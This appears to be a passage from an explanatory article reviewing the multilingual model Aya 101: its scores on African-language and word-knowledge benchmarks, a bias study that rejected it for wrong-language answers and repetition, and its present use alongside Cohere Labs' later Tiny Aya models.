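The two zeros lower Aya 101's average considerably. Both tasks require output in a strict format, and a score of exactly zero suggests a formatting failure rather than a complete lack of knowledge about the words. Without these tasks, its average would be 45.8, ahead of Llama 3.1 (44.6) and close to Gemma 2 (47.0), though both models are much larger. Aya 101 was also not trained on most of the 64 languages.

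Aya 101's weakness in knowledge and mathematics is harder to excuse. The knowledge questions offer four options, so guessing would score about 25%. On a smaller version of the benchmark that includes English, Aya 101 answered only 11.6% of the mathematics questions correctly in English, compared with 85.6% for Gemma 2. Its weakness is therefore due more to its general ability than to its command of African languages.

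On the smaller version, Aya 101 also performed more evenly across languages than Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. It averaged 61.8 in English and 42.2 across 14 African languages, a gap of about 20 points, compared with 37 for Gemma 2 and 40 for Llama 3.1. Aya 101's gap was smaller mostly because its English was weaker, but its African average was higher than Llama 3.1's (39.9) and close to Gemma 2's (43.5), even though it was not trained on five of the 14 languages (Kinyarwanda, Lingala, Luganda, Oromo and Wolof).

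A specialised model could still do much better on a single task. The 3.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB, the translation model that supplied much of Aya 101's training data, scored 40.4 when translating into African languages, compared with 23.4 for Aya 101. Ojo and colleagues also warn that they cannot rule out overlap between the models' training data and the test questions. One partial overlap is known for Aya 101. The summarisation test uses articles from XL-Sum, and Aya 101 was finetuned on other articles from that dataset.

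### Word knowledge in thousands of languages

Chang and Bafna (2025), in *ChiKhaPo*, tested something more basic, which was whether models know individual words. Their benchmark has four kinds of task, each with one version that translates into English and one that translates from it:

- The model translates a word on its own, in 2,746 languages.
- It translates a word that appears in a sentence, in 525 languages.
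- It receives a sentence and the start of its translation, and the researchers record the probability it gives to the correct next word, in 211 languages.
- It translates a whole sentence, and the researchers count how many words it got right, ignoring grammar and word order, in the same 211 languages.

Aya 101 had the highest average on five of the eight tests, in a field of six open models. Four of the models scored as follows, in percent:

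| Test | Aya 101 (13B) | Aya 23 (8B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) | BLOOMZ (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single word, into English | 4.8 | 4.8 | 14.0 | 9.0 |
| Single word, from English | 3.4 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| Word in a sentence, into English | 29.0 | 21.0 | 15.3 | 3.8 |
| Word in a sentence, from English | 14.2 | 7.2 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| Next word, into English | 36.1 | 26.2 | 35.3 | 42.7 |
| Next word, from English | 14.2 | 7.2 | 11.7 | 10.2 |
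| Whole sentence, into English | 65.6 | 52.9 | 58.0 | 1.1 |
| Whole sentence, from English | 35.9 | 26.4 | 26.4 | 3.7 |

Aya 23's focus on fewer languages in more depth left it worse than Aya 101 at translating sentences into English. Aya 101 scored 75.3% against 65.1% on Indo-European languages, and 56.2% against 33.1% on Atlantic-Congo languages, the African family that includes Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. Chang and Bafna found that whether a model officially supports a language was one of the best predictors of its score.

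But Aya 101 had some advantages besides coverage. It was the largest model in the test, and the others had 2 to 8 billion parameters. The sentences came from FLORES+, which is descended from the translation benchmark FLORES-200. Aryabumi and colleagues count translation among the tasks the Aya models were trained on, though they kept the FLORES-200 test sentences out of training. Chang and Bafna also chose a prompt for each model after trying several in Spanish, and they warn that next-word probabilities may not be comparable between models.

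BLOOMZ's results show that a single test can be misleading. It gave the correct English word a higher probability than any other model did, but got almost nothing right when asked to translate a sentence, which suggests that it did not follow the instruction. The tests used a 7-billion-parameter version of BLOOMZ, so they do not establish how Aya 101 compares with the full-size model.

No model did well outside the better-documented languages. Across the 2,746 languages in the single-word test, the best model averaged 14% and Aya 101 averaged under 5%.

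### A study that dropped Aya 101

Rinki, Raj and colleagues (2025) tried Aya 101 and rejected it in favour of mT0, the model it was meant to improve on. Their paper, *Purdah and Patriarchy*, studied social biases in stories, to-do lists and descriptions of hobbies that models wrote in ten South Asian languages. They found that Aya 101 often answered in English when asked for Hindi, and that it repeated itself. Asked in English to describe the hobbies of a married Hindu man and to answer in Hindi, it produced "Reading, writing, gardening" over and over, in English. It also took more than 18 hours to write 144 answers.

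The prompts may have put Aya 101 at a disadvantage because they were in English and ended with an instruction such as "Answer in Hindi". mT0 had been finetuned on English prompts paired with text in other languages, whereas much of the data that the Aya team added has the prompt and the answer in the same language. The example on Cohere Labs' model card is also a Hindi question meant to be answered in Hindi. Rinki and colleagues tried prompts in the target languages and found that the answers were often worse, but they do not report separate results for Aya 101. A fair test would give both models the same requests in Hindi.

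Even so, a model built to follow instructions in 101 languages should be able to follow one as simple as "Answer in Hindi". The prompt language also does not explain the repetition, which the Aya team's own annotators had noticed too.

The slow speed probably had more to do with the set-up than with the model. Aya 101 and mT0 have the same architecture and number of parameters, so they should take about the same time to produce a token. Aya 101 took about seven and a half minutes per answer, while the team generated around 10,000 mT0 entries per language, including edited versions and translations, in about 17 hours. Aya 101 tends to write longer answers, but not nearly long enough to explain the difference. Rinki and colleagues list the settings they used for mT0 but not those for Aya 101, so the cause is unclear.

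This study contradicts the Aya team's preference tests, in which people preferred Aya 101's Hindi answers and mT0, rather than Aya 101, sometimes replied in the wrong language. Those tests used Hindi prompts, so which model works better may depend on how people prompt them.

### Tiny Aya and the present use of Aya 101

Cohere Labs' later model *Aya Expanse 32B* covers only the same 23 languages as Aya 23. In February 2026, the lab widened its coverage again with *Tiny Aya*, a family of models for more than 70 languages. Each has 3.35 billion parameters, about a quarter as many as Aya 101, and the lab designed them to run on modest local hardware.

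*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (October 2026) compares Tiny Aya with other models of up to 9 billion parameters and finds that it strongly favours the languages with the most resources and underperforms in low- and mid-resource ones. Its base version scored 94.9% in Arabic, less than a point below the best base model of any size in the study, but 92.0% in Amharic, where the best model scored 99.1%. The other models come from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, so the study does not show how Tiny Aya compares with Aya 101 in these languages.

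Aya 101 still has a small following. Its Hugging Face page had 640 likes in May 2025, and an archived copy from June 2026 showed 5,441 downloads in the preceding month. Downloads are a rough guide, since one user or automated system can account for many of them. The model's remaining advantages are its wide language coverage and its licence, which allows commercial use, unlike those of Aya Expanse and Cohere Labs' *tiny-aya-global*. But the AfroBench results suggest that anyone who can use a hosted commercial model has had better options since at least 2024, even for African languages.

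Researchers now use Aya 101 mainly as a point of comparison, as in AfroBench and ChiKhaPo. The project's data is more widely used than the model. Hooker told VentureBeat at the launch that people would pick languages from the dataset and build models for them. Aryabumi and colleagues did so for Aya 23, using about 55,000 of the human-written pairs. In 2024, 180 researchers in 28 teams joined Expedition Aya, a six-week challenge that Cohere For AI organised to encourage multilingual projects.

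Researchers were still using the Aya project's data in 2026. *Multilingual Reasoning Cascades Need More Context* (2026) uses the project's human-written test questions in six languages, including Yoruba and Telugu. *Convex Dataset Valuation for Post-Training* (2026) uses Aya's training data to study how examples in some languages can improve a model in others. One target language, Danish, has only 97 examples in that study, while Marathi has 3,545, even though the Aya project classes Danish as mid-resourced and Marathi as lower-resourced.
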